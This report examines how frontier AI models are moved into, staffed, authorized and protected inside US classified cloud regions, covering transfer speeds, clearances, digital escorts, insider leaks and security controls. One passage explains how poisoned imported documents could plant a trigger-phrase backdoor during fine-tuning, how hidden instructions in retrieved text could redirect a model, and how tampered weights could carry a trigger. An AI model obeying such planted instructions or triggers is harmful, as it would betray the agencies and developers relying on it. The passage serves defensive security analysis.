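Congress has added requirements for intelligence agencies at the last step. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, reproduced by ETO AGORA, requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set standards for testing models in proportion to their risk, and for a secure environment in which agencies can test models before acquiring them. The community's AI policies must also apply, as far as possible, to publicly available models that agencies host in classified environments.

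Moving the weights across the boundary leaves copies in the staging bucket, in high-side storage, on the serving machines and perhaps on the filtering system. The low-side copies may be the easiest to steal. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that the data staging areas around classified nuclear systems often have fewer restrictions than the systems themselves. A developer should make sure the staging copy is deleted after each transfer.

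The transfer itself is quick. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte, which takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second. Owl Cyber Defense (2023) advertises data-center cross-domain devices with maximum bandwidths of 1 and 10 gigabits per second.

| Model | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
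| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| 5 trillion parameters at 16 bits | 10 terabytes | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |

Filtering and repeated transmission would slow real transfers. But even at a tenth of the slower speed, the one-terabyte model would cross in less than a day, so bandwidth can't explain a release lag of months. A thief with an equally fast path out could steal the weights just as quickly, which is why some designs for protecting weights cap outward speed.

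### Why data moves down more slowly than up

The main danger in moving data up to the high side is malicious content, and machines can do most of the scanning for it. The transfer doesn't reveal the high side's secrets, because the sender already has the data. Anything moving down from the high side might contain classified information, which a machine can't reliably recognize.

Under Australian rules, an organization's chief information security officer, or a person or service the officer has approved, must review, authorize and digitally sign data before it leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. Imports do not need this prior approval. For manual exports, staff must then validate the signature, check for unsuitable classification markings and search all text for keywords. Even so, the Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that human reviewers are poor at finding hidden content without technical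 help, especially when there is a lot of material.

This makes it hard for a developer to support its own model. A crash report or a sample of bad answers may include part of a classified prompt, so it has to wait for review or stay inside. The developer's engineers also can't log in from their office to fix the problem, because the Australian guidance says never to access classified systems from an untrusted low-side device. They have to rely on cleared colleagues inside the region or reproduce the fault on a copy outside it. A model fine-tuned on classified data is even harder to release, because its weights may retain some of that data in a form that no keyword search would find.

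The same asymmetry helps keep weights in. Cross-domain solutions also monitor the volume of traffic and act when it passes a threshold, so a multi-terabyte export should stand out on a path that normally carries reports and messages. An attacker could instead hide data inside approved files. The Australian guidance says a cross-domain solution can reduce how much gets through this way but can't eliminate it. At one megabyte a day, an attacker would need more than 2,700 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model, though a 256-bit encryption key would fit in a single message.

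However, export review can fail to protect a developer's property. The reviewer decides whether a file contains information too sensitive for the low side. Since a company's weights may be unclassified, a reviewer could follow the rules and still approve their release. A developer would need an explicit rule that its weights never leave the region, whatever their classification.

### Whether "air-gapped" is the right word

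A network fed by an automated diode does not meet the official US definition of an air gap. AWS calls its Secret Region air-gapped, but it also offers a diode service that feeds its classified regions. Oracle also uses the term for a product that can receive updates through a cross-domain solution. An Oracle installation updated only from hand-carried disks would come closer to the definition, as would a Google installation that staff load from a portable drive.

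Providers can find support for the looser use of "air-gapped". The Australian guidance treats a network as air-gapped if data enters and leaves only by removable media or a secure cross-domain solution. But it also classes diodes and cross-domain solutions as permanent connections, which are likely to undermine the benefits of an air gap without strong controls. The US glossary's entry for *logical perimeter*, reproduced by NIST, uses "air gap" in a second sense, for the point at which an appropriate authority reliably reviews a system's output before others receive it. A region with an inward diode and human review of every export could meet that definition.

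A provider might describe a cloud region as air-gapped whether its connection to outside networks is a diode that only lets data in or a guard that can pass data both ways. A thief could send model weights out through the guard but not through the diode. A developer would therefore learn more by asking for a list of every outward path and who can approve its use than by relying on the term "air-gapped".

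### What an inward path still lets in

A one-way path into the region protects secrets better than it protects the software that handles them. The most direct threat is a malicious update. A signature proves only that someone with the developer's or vendor's key signed the file. If an attacker altered the software before it was signed, or stole the key, the region will still verify and install the file. Updates are especially useful to an attacker because they often run with high privileges.

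Malware that enters through a diode can't use it to report back or receive new instructions. It can still carry out preplanned actions, such as corrupting weights, switching off logs or copying files to any disk someone connects. The Australian Cyber Security Centre also lists malware that enters by the upward path to leak data by a downward one. Operators therefore have to consider an inward diode and a separate outward guard together, even if different teams run them.

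Scanning also misses ordinary vulnerabilities. *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain*, a sponsored article by Sonatype, which sells tools for this problem, argues that import checks cover malware, file type and origin but not the components inside a program. In Sonatype's analysis of some open-source flight-control software, a scan of the shipped components found no violations. But a third of those components had no usable version number, so the scanner could not have matched them to a known flaw.

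Poisoned data is harder to catch than malicious code because it need not contain any code. Suppose an attacker plants misleading documents in a public collection that an agency later imports. A malware scanner would pass them as harmless text files. If the agency fine-tunes a model on them, the model could learn to behave differently whenever a certain phrase appears. A model that only reads the documents while answering a question might follow instructions hidden in the text.

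The weights can carry a similar flaw if someone tampered with the original training. The signature will still be valid because the developer released those weights, and tests inside the region are unlikely to include a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows. If the developer discovers the problem later, the warning and the replacement model have to cross the same boundary. Sonatype estimates that a fix takes days if transfers follow a weekly schedule, and a quarter of a year if staff treat each transfer as an exception.

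## Who may build, run and enter a classified region

People who work in a classified region need personnel clearances, and their employer needs a facility clearance. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) handles both for most private companies. It screens for people who might betray the government. A developer would want the screening to catch anyone who might steal a model, including someone who would never pass secrets to a foreign power but might take weights to a competitor.

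### Personnel clearances

An employer has the applicant fill in a questionnaire about relatives, foreign contacts, past addresses, finances and drug use. Investigators check the answers against records and, for a Top Secret clearance, interview the applicant and people who know them. Adjudicators then weigh the findings under 13 guidelines, including one on foreign influence, and decide whether the applicant is eligible.

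ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reports DCSA's latest averages for contractors' first clearances:

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

DCSA used to report the fastest 90% of cases and now averages all of them, so part of any apparent slowdown comes from the new method. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives lower government-wide averages of 92 days for Secret and 205 for Top Secret, counting only the fastest 90%. Those averages include a very large number of military recruits, according to ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026), so they are a poor guide for a company.

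Even the contractor average may be too optimistic for an AI developer. According to the Performance Accountability Council, the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations take 60 days on average, against 97 days for all contractor cases. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the slowest tenth would average about 430 days, but they differ somewhat, so this is a rough estimate. Researchers with family abroad or long foreign residence are probably in that slowest tenth more often than most. DCSA's backlog has also grown, from 98,000 cases in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

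Some workers can start sooner. When a vetted worker moves to a new employer within the Defense Department's system, the transfer takes about two days, which makes an existing clearance valuable. Agencies can also let people start work on a preliminary determination, after clean forms, fingerprints and a few quick checks, while the full investigation continues. The council estimates that about 80% of workers don't have to wait for a final decision. A developer might reasonably ask whether anyone who administers the servers holding its weights is still working on a preliminary determination.

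Continuous vetting has largely replaced reinvestigation every five years. Automated checks flag new information about cleared people, and security staff review the alerts. About 984,000 contractor staff are in the program. ClearanceJobs reports industry complaints that DCSA gives no reliable timeline for resolving alerts, and that some people with open cases are still working in trusted positions.

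A clearance makes someone eligible for classified information, but they also need a reason to see it, known as need-to-know. This rule works better for analysts than for cloud administrators, who have no need to read a customer's files but do need control of the machines that hold them. Under need-to-know, administrators may not open those files, but only permissions and encryption can prevent them from doing so.

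### Facility clearances

A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance, as Jones explains in *Getting a Facility Clearance*. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it. DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 application packages a year, returns 67% of them as incomplete, and publishes no processing time.

Under DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the Defense Department's security rules for cloud services, a provider without a facility clearance cannot get an Impact Level 6 authorization until it has a contract that involves classified work. DCSA needs such a contract before it can clear the facility. A new entrant therefore has to find a customer before it has an approved product.

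A developer that does no classified work faces the same obstacle, and without a facility clearance it cannot get its staff cleared. DCSA also looks at who owns and manages a company, which could make it harder for developers with large foreign investors to get a facility clearance.

### The people who run the regions

AWS offers round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens in its Top Secret cloud. Oracle staffs its operations centers with its own employees, who hold "the highest levels" of clearance even though some of the regions handle only Secret data. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes Azure Government Secret, which now has three regions, as "operated by cleared US citizens".

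None of these descriptions gives a headcount. A developer would want to know how many people can reach the storage and memory of the machines that run its model.

DISA tightened its rules for provider staff in June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026) explains that everyone with access to the information systems, including on-call engineers and outside vendors, now counts as an administrator. At Impact Levels 4 to 6, they need a Tier 3 investigation, the kind that supports a Secret clearance. Level 6 also requires US citizenship, eligibility for classified access and need-to-know. InfusionPoints, which sells compliance services, supports the aim but argues that providers need a longer transition because they don't control how fast the government investigates people.

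### Digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, national or permanent resident. Microsoft worked around this rule with "digital escorts", cleared people in the United States who entered commands for foreign engineers.

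The engineer opened a support ticket, an escort accepted it, and the two met on Microsoft Teams. The engineer sent commands, and the escort pasted them into the government system. Insight Global, a staffing contractor, advertised the escort job at a starting wage of $18 an hour. The main requirement was a Secret clearance, and technical skills were preferred. Its team of about 50 handled hundreds of interactions with China-based staff each month. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts "would have no idea" if a script with a harmless name did something malicious.

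The escort arrangement covered Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. DISA said escorts worked "in select unclassified environments". ProPublica did not report escorts in Microsoft's Secret or Top Secret regions, and Microsoft's account of Azure Government Secret is incompatible with using them. ProPublica reported that Microsoft confirmed a similar practice in its cloud for civilian agencies.

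Microsoft said its foreign workers had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that it had told the government about the arrangement. ProPublica then obtained the security plan Microsoft submitted in February 2025. The 125-page plan described escorted access for "non-screened personnel" but did not mention China or foreign engineers. DISA had reviewed and accepted the plan.

The rules then changed in several steps:

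- In July 2025, Microsoft stopped using China-based teams for Defense Department clouds, according to a company statement quoted in Windows Central's *Literally no one seems to know anything about this*.
- In August, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation and an outside audit. The department still said that escorted engineers from other countries might be "an acceptable risk", ProPublica found.
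- In September, the department limited the work to people from non-adversarial countries. It also required technically qualified escorts and logs of every command, ProPublica reported.
- In December, Congress put the ban into law, as Dudley and Burke (2025) reported in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work*. It covers direct and indirect access from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the full text in Asia Times.
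- The June 2026 rules allow escorts only for physical visits by people such as cleaners and inspectors, in InfusionPoints' reading. Anyone who gives technical support must meet the personnel requirements.

The Pentagon did not comment on the progress of its inquiries when Congress acted, so the public does not know whether any of the engineers did harm. The law may also depend on people's location rather than their nationality, since the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* describes a ban on individuals "in covered nations".

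Escorting failed because the cleared escorts didn't understand the work of the uncleared engineers they were supervising. Classified regions avoid this problem during live support calls, since no engineer abroad can join one on a Secret network, but it remains with software updates. Erickson said that when an underlying cloud service breaks, only the people who work on it know how to fix it. In a classified region, their fix arrives as an update, and cleared staff install code they may not fully understand.

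Indy Crowley, who presented Microsoft's escort idea to officials, argued that the government couldn't say who had written other vendors' software either. He was defending his employer's plan, but he had a point, because clearance rules apply to the people who operate a region, while a global commercial workforce writes much of its software.

### What cleared insiders have taken

Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, held a Top Secret clearance and could search SIPRNet far beyond what her unit needed. In 2010 she gave WikiLeaks more than 700,000 documents, including about 250,000 diplomatic cables. She had copied files onto rewritable CDs inside a SCIF, disguising one as a Lady Gaga album, and walked out with them. In response, the Defense Department disabled writing to removable media on most SIPRNet computers. Executive Order 13587 (2011) also led to the insider threat programs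 that organizations handling classified information must now run. These combine monitoring of computer use with information from human resources and other offices.

Edward Snowden had access through his job as a systems administrator for NSA contractors. Administrators routinely move large numbers of files, so his copying didn't stand out. He left Hawaii in May 2013 with documents on portable drives. The House Intelligence Committee put the total at about 1.5 million, though how many he kept is disputed. The NSA then began requiring two people for sensitive administrator tasks and announced plans to cut the number of its system administrators by about 90%.

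Jack Teixeira was a junior airman who maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts. He received a Top Secret clearance despite a high school suspension over remarks about weapons. From 2022 he typed up classified reports for friends on Discord, a chat service, and later printed documents and photographed them at home. By most counts, he had shared hundreds of documents before his arrest in April 2023. Colleagues had caught him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need for his job, and the Air Force's inspector general found that some supervisors deliberately failed to report it. The Defense Department later ordered tighter control of Top Secret documents and better detection of electronic devices in SCIFs.

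The three failures show how much damage a single mistake can cause when a cleared person has broad access. In each case, the response included new limits on what insiders could do, not only better background checks. Clearance may still be useful, because these are three failures among millions of cleared people, and nobody can count the spies it rejected or deterred.

Snowden's case is the most worrying for model weights. Manning's disks and Teixeira's printouts could not have held a model of several terabytes, but portable drives can, and an administrator may have a legitimate reason to copy large files. A two-person rule and a ban on removable storage would do more to stop such an administrator than another clearance interview.

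### An AI developer's workforce

How many of a developer's staff would need clearances depends on what the region does. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting frontier models, list training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) as tasks that need direct access to weights. Adding the people who maintain and secure the systems gives roughly seven roles:

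| Role | What they touch | Needed inside to serve a model | Needed inside to train one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training researchers | Training code, new weights | No | Yes |
| Fine-tuning researchers | Weights, training code | Only to customize the model | Yes |
| Interpretability researchers | Weights | Rarely | Yes |
| Inference engineers | Weights, serving software | Yes, a few | Yes |
| Cluster engineers | Training jobs, storage | Mostly the provider's staff | Yes |
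| Security engineers | Keys, logs | Yes, a few | Yes |
| Data-center technicians | Machines, drives | Provider's staff | Provider's staff |

A developer might need only a small cleared team of inference and security engineers to serve a finished model in a classified region. To train a model there, it would need clearances for most of its technical staff, many of whom probably couldn't get them.

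Only US citizens can hold a clearance. In rare cases, a non-citizen with a special skill can receive a limited authorization for information up to Secret, but not Top Secret. MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which studied authors at a leading AI conference in 2022, found that 37% of the top researchers at US institutions earned their first degree in the United States and 38% in China. Where someone earned their first degree is an imperfect measure of citizenship, because some who studied abroad have since naturalized and some US graduates are foreign. The figures also cover universities as well as companies. Still, they suggest that a citizens-only rule could exclude a large share of the people who know how to build frontier models.

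A developer could let the excluded researchers write code outside the region for cleared colleagues to inspect and run. This would prevent the researchers from accessing the weights directly, but it would have the same problem as using escorts unless the reviewers were as skilled as the researchers. Skilled reviewers who already have clearances are scarce, and clearing new ones takes about eight months on average.

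Cleared researchers also each need a desk in a SCIF with a connection to the region, because they can't open a Top Secret session from an ordinary office. AWS says the traditional route to classified access can take more than three years, including construction, accreditation and network approval. It also cites research in which 44% of defense contractors called access to classified environments their biggest challenge in working with the government.

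AWS is promoting an alternative from Westway Services Group, which rents out space in accredited facilities already connected to the AWS Top Secret cloud. The two firms, which both profit from the arrangement, say approved companies can start within weeks rather than years. They also advertise cutting onboarding time by over 70%, which is a weaker promise because a 70% cut from three years still leaves almost eleven months.

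Westway lists sites in Herndon and Chantilly, Virginia; St. Louis; and Aurora, Colorado, and plans another in Huntsville, Alabama, for 2026. None is near San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. Shared space could suit a small support team near Washington, but it would hardly accommodate a research department.

### Government vetting or private vetting

The argument for government vetting is that only the state can check an applicant against its own intelligence. A foreign service that prepares an agent for years will supply good references and a clean record. The government may know from an intercepted message or a defector that something is wrong, but a private investigator can't find this out. Federal law also bars most private employers from giving polygraph tests. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their private scheme, which sorts staff into five sensitivity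 levels, only approximates government clearance. They leave open whether developers will need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new laws.

Defenders of private vetting can point out that Manning, Snowden and Teixeira all passed government vetting. A company can interview references, monitor for unusual behavior and require two people to approve any operation on the weights without waiting for DCSA. It can also vet the foreign researchers whom a clearance requirement would exclude. The task force behind the draft wants developers to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, but the average new Top Secret clearance takes longer than that.

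Private vetting can probably come close to a government clearance in guarding against ordinary insiders, such as a disgruntled employee or someone tempted by a competitor's money. It is much weaker against a patient intelligence service, the attacker SL5 is meant to stop. Access to government intelligence about specific applicants would help most against that threat, and the government could in principle provide it without requiring every researcher to hold a clearance. Until it does, a developer could seek clearances for the few people who control encryption keys or can export weights, and rely on private vetting and strict technical limits for everyone else.

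## How a region and each of its services are authorized

Even after a classified region is built and has cleared staff, a government official must authorize it before it can be used, by accepting in writing the risk of running it at a given classification level. The official weighs the harm to the government if its information leaked, changed or became unavailable, but no step in the process requires anyone to weigh the harm to a developer if someone stole its model.

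### Separate tracks for defense and intelligence

For Defense Department data up to Secret, DISA issues a provisional authorization at Impact Level 6 (IL6). The rules are in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), which DISA has since revised. This guide and a second one, for agencies that use the clouds, replaced the single Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide, according to *What are the 2024 DoD Cloud Computing Security Requirements (SRG)* (2024) by Schellman, an accredited firm that assesses clouds for federal use.

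Neither the current provider guide nor its predecessor covers work above Secret. DISA's *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* (2016) left such work to existing defense and intelligence policies. The intelligence community authorizes its systems under Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503. The chief information officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence delegates authorization decisions to individual agencies, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

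The authorization track depends on whose data it is as well as its classification level. A military system that handles sensitive compartmented information needs an intelligence authorization even if a defense official has already approved it. Google's air-gapped cloud could host Secret work for intelligence agencies before it could do so for the Defense Department. Google's first announcement, Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization*, covered both levels for intelligence agencies but only Top Secret for defense.

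A developer whose model runs in both a Secret and a Top Secret region may therefore deal with two sets of officials with different paperwork. Carroll finds that the intelligence side can be faster because it has fewer layers and a single process.

### The controls behind both tracks

Both tracks draw on NIST's Special Publication (SP) 800-53, a catalog of more than 1,000 security requirements, or "controls". The controls range from limits on failed logins to rules for destroying disks. NIST expects organizations to choose the controls that suit their systems, and other programs provide standard selections, called baselines. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) provides the baselines for unclassified clouds.

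For classified and other national security systems, the choice of security controls follows Instruction 1253 of the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSSI 1253). According to Microsoft, an agency rates a system low, moderate or high for each of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and CNSSI 1253 assigns SP 800-53 controls to each combination of ratings. Overlays then add or adjust controls for a particular kind of data or system.

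An IL6 authorization combines several of these sets:

- the FedRAMP High baseline;
- the Defense Department's own additions to FedRAMP;
- the CNSSI 1253 controls for high confidentiality and high integrity;
- an overlay for classified information.

Microsoft advertises Azure Government Secret as the "first and only" classified cloud with an IL6 authorization at high confidentiality and integrity. The newer DISA guide requires those ratings from every provider, so they should no longer set Azure apart. Customers settle availability in their contracts.

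Some of the department's additions affect who could read a developer's weights. Schellman's list includes controls that give the "organization" authority over encryption keys and physical custody of them. The organization is presumably the agency, which wants to keep the provider's staff out of its files. These controls don't help a developer keep the agency from reading the weights, and they could complicate a plan in which the developer holds the keys.

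### From categorization to monitoring

Before the formal steps begin, a provider needs a Defense Department organization to sponsor it. An agency building a system on the cloud must find an official with authority over that kind of system. Carroll found no central directory of these officials, and the Air Force alone has had more than two dozen. The process then has six steps:

1. **Categorize.** The agency decides how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do. This determines the impact level.
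2. **Select controls.** Most military and intelligence systems need several hundred. Officials differ on which matter most and rarely publish their preferences.
3. **Implement them.** The provider or contractor configures the system, writes the procedures and collects evidence, such as scan results.
4. **Assess.** For an IL6 cloud, an accredited outside firm tests the controls, and DISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency jointly validate its report. The Defense Department may also run its own penetration tests, in which testers try to break in.
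5. **Authorize.** DISA's authorizing official decides whether to issue the provisional authorization. The agency's own official then decides whether to authorize the particular system that the agency runs on the cloud.
6. **Monitor.** The provider and agency track changes and new weaknesses for as long as the system operates.

AWS's *Department of Defense Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* calls its provisional authorization "a reusable certification", but agencies can reuse it only in part. An authorization covers people and procedures as well as software, so an agency that uses the same model for a different purpose generally needs a new one. The agency can still inherit earlier work. Carroll reports that an approved platform can satisfy more than 80% of the controls for an application designed to run on it.

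Nobody publishes reliable figures on how long authorization takes. One cybersecurity firm told Carroll about 20 projects that took up to 36 months, more than half of which lost time just getting passwords and portal access. An authorization can last three years, though some expire after one because the program has no guaranteed funding beyond the first year.

Monitoring is the weakest step. The government has required continuous monitoring since 2014, but many officials still look at a system closely only when its authorization is about to expire. Between reviews, a "significant" change may need fresh approval. The rules don't define "significant" precisely, so whether a new version of a model counts could depend on the official.

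### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025, the Defense Department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that it has five phases and ten principles and replaces the department's previous framework. It is meant to replace static paperwork with continuous automated checks. Carroll considers it the most comprehensive reform so far but too recent to judge. She expects it to work best for cloud-hosted applications that fit existing government platforms, which might include a model served through an established provider.

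Congress addressed approval delays in Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which sets department-wide deadlines, lets applicants appeal when approvals stall, and requires officials to justify delays in writing. Those rules bind the military but not the intelligence officials who approve Top Secret services. FedRAMP 20x, a separate program to automate FedRAMP, covers only unclassified clouds.

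Slow approval can also make a region less secure. An AWS employee told Carroll that the process can make it harder for the company to bring more secure designs to its Secret and Top Secret partitions. The classified cloud might therefore lack a protection that a developer relies on in the commercial cloud.

### Approval service by service

DISA authorizes specific cloud offerings rather than whole providers. An offering can contain dozens of services, and each must be within the approved scope. Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, which Google last reviewed in April 2026, lists the items in scope at IL6, including Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash, servers with GPUs, online prediction (answering requests with a deployed model), key management, and hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that store keys).

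The list doesn't include Google's own accelerators (TPUs) or a managed training service. It has no version numbers for Gemini Pro and Flash, so an agency can't tell from it how old the available models are.

At Top Secret, Microsoft's *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025) announced ICD 503 authorization for 26 more products on January 16, 2025, months after the company had installed GPT-4 in that cloud. Two of them matter most here:

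- Azure OpenAI Service offers OpenAI's models, including GPT-4o at the time, through an interface that Microsoft manages. OpenAI doesn't receive the prompts or answers.
- Azure Machine Learning lets customers train and deploy open models or bring their own.

If a service is missing from such a list, an agency can't rely on the provider's authorization to use it, even though its software may already be installed in the region. If the missing service is the one that serves models, the agency can wait, or its engineers can rent approved GPU servers, install serving software themselves and include all of it in the agency's own authorization package. Someone who wanted to train a model in Google's cloud could likewise run their own training code on the GPU servers.

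This workaround can change who has access to the weights. Under DISA's division of responsibilities, a customer of a finished application manages little more than its user accounts, while a customer that rents servers controls their operating systems, applications and storage. The agency's administrators could probably copy any weights they loaded onto rented servers, whereas a managed service can keep the files under the provider's control. This hardly matters for an open model, which anyone can download, but the developer of a closed model might reasonably refuse to deliver it until the managed service is approved.

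A developer could instead offer its own service on top of AWS's or Microsoft's region. The service would inherit the provider's controls, but DISA would still have to assess the developer's software and authorize it separately. If the underlying cloud lost its authorization, the developer's service could lose its authorization too.

### When each provider reached each level

When a region opens, an agency may not be able to run every service there, because some services may not be approved until years later.

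| Provider | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Region opened in 2017 | Accredited region went live in 2014 |
| Microsoft | IL6 authorization in force; start date not given | Generally available in 2021; Azure OpenAI authorized in January 2025 |
| Google | Intelligence work before May 2025; IL6 in May 2025 | Before May 2025 |
| Oracle | Offered by 2024 | Offered by 2024 |

Google gained IL6 authorization about eight years after AWS opened its Secret region, but by then it could offer AI there. Palmer (2025), in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level*, announced that Gemini was available at both IL6 and Top Secret. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud had been open for more than three years before officials authorized Azure OpenAI there, partly because the service was much newer than the cloud. The range of services authorized in a region is therefore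 a better guide for a developer choosing one than the provider's years of experience.

Palmer also notes that Google can run this cloud in its own data centers as well as on customers' sites. A developer therefore can't tell from the product's name alone who controls the machines.

### What an authorization means for weights

An authorization gives model weights some protection. Encryption, access limits and monitoring apply to every file the system holds, and outside assessors have tested these controls. But the Defense Department owns all data that its users place in the cloud unless the contract says otherwise. If agency staff upload a model, the developer should make sure the contract preserves its ownership.

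After a subpoena or a contracting officer's request, the provider must also be able to isolate an agency's data for investigators or give them a forensic image, which is an exact digital copy. An image of storage that held the weights would contain them, so a copy could lawfully leave the developer's control. The ordinary controls against theft wouldn't stop this.

The controls also pose a technical problem because they predate large AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (February 2026) compared widely used standards, including SP 800-53, with the needs of data centers that train frontier models. It found that many existing controls still apply, but that their designers didn't have AI training in mind.

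Its most fundamental gap concerns traffic inside the cluster. Conventional defenses watch data entering and leaving a data center, or passing between separate parts of it. During training, accelerators exchange huge volumes of data directly, over networks with no point where a security tool could inspect or block it. An attacker inside the cluster could move weights between machines undetected. In a classified region, the attacker would still have to get the weights past the boundary, so the gap is less useful for network theft than in an ordinary data center. It could still help an insider who moves the weights to a machine with a removable drive.

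The foundation found that existing standards also don't adequately protect the systems that store checkpoints, the snapshots engineers save during training so that a failure doesn't force them to start again. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. A region that only serves finished models creates fewer of these copies, but fine-tuning a model there can also produce them.

The third concern is the baseboard management controller, a small processor on a server's motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), the first public draft of NIST's SP 800-239, the controller works independently of the operating system and can install firmware or change how the server starts. An attacker who controls it can operate at a lower level than the security software. The foundation adds that a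 compromise of the management systems can spread across a whole cluster.

Guo and Tomlinson also warn that an accelerator's memory may still hold remnants of one customer's work when the next customer's job begins. Since agencies share hardware in a classified region, an assessor should check that the system clears this memory. Their draft describes a three-way "Trust Dilemma": users want to protect their data, model owners their weights, and operators their infrastructure. In a classified region, these parties are the agency, the developer and the cloud provider, but the authorization process gives a formal role only to the agency and the provider.

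Neither study examined a classified region. The foundation considered single-owner centers used only to train models. Guo and Tomlinson left the building, the staff and much of the supply chain out of scope, and NIST's guidance doesn't bind national security systems unless the officials responsible for them adopt it. Classified regions still have gaps, mostly inside the cluster, but they already do better than most data centers on some of these points. For example, the foundation says that standards outside classified work rarely require enough protection against emanations, while accredited classified facilities are reviewed for them.

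### Whether overlays can close the gaps

The foundation recommends building on the existing standards by adding an overlay for AI to SP 800-53's controls for high-impact systems. Until that overlay exists, operators can restrict access to checkpoint storage, isolate the networks that reach management controllers, and vet firmware suppliers. NIST has already published an overlay for supercomputers, which Guo and Tomlinson plan to build on, and the draft SL5 standard is an overlay on SP 800-53. The IL6 process already adds overlays to suit particular data and missions, so it could accommodate one for AI without a new kind of authorization.

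This approach should work well for checkpoints and management controllers, because the main task there is to apply familiar controls to assets the standards don't cover. It is harder to apply to traffic between accelerators. An overlay can require operators to inspect that traffic, but they can't comply if the hardware has no point where inspection is possible. The foundation accepts that closing some gaps will take new technical mechanisms. Until those exist, operators could compensate by closely monitoring every point where data leaves the cluster.

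IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* suggests that NIST work with the Defense Department and other agencies to develop a dedicated standard for AI data centers. Such a standard could cover the building, staff and chips together, but officials could probably apply an overlay to classified regions sooner because they already know how to use one.

Either would depend on people who can test it. Carroll reports that assessors routinely ask for irrelevant hardware documents when they review cloud systems, and that few have the expertise to assess AI. An assessor who doesn't know that a checkpoint contains the whole model could approve its storage as an ordinary backup.

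## Serving frontier models inside classified regions

Microsoft installed GPT-4, the first frontier model in a classified region, in its Top Secret cloud in May 2024, but officials did not authorize its use until January 2025. Providers now bring in new models much faster, and cleared users can choose among several companies' models. But developers can see very little of what happens to a model once it is inside. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic tested who controls a model after its developer delivers it.

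### From GPT-4 to the Pentagon agreements

Microsoft announced the GPT-4 installation on May 7, 2024, after 18 months of work. The work must have begun around November 2022, before GPT-4 was public, so much of it probably went into preparing the cloud rather than the model. In DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024), William Chappell, a Microsoft chief technology officer, said isolation was appealing because the owner of an internet-connected system always has to defend it against people probing for weaknesses. He expected agencies to fine-tune the model and add their own data. He wouldn't predict an approval date, because the government controlled that process.

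After the Top Secret authorization in January 2025, DISA approved the same service at Impact Level 6 in early February, according to Microsoft (2025).

AWS opened Bedrock, its managed service for running models, in its Top Secret cloud that same January. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock launches with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* lists two models at launch: an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an Amazon model that helps software search documents by meaning. Bedrock already had authority to operate when AWS announced it, so customers avoided the wait that Microsoft's customers had faced.

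Anthropic also made models for national security users, called Claude Gov. The Defense Department began using them in March 2025 through other companies' platforms, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, but the court does not say when.

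In May 2025, Google's Gemini became available at Impact Level 6 and Top Secret on Google's air-gapped cloud, which customers can run themselves. By the end of August 2025, OpenAI's o3 was running on the Los Alamos supercomputer Venado, after an OpenAI representative carried the weights there by hand. Microsoft added GPT-5.2 to its Secret and Top Secret clouds on January 15, 2026, according to its *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government* (2026).

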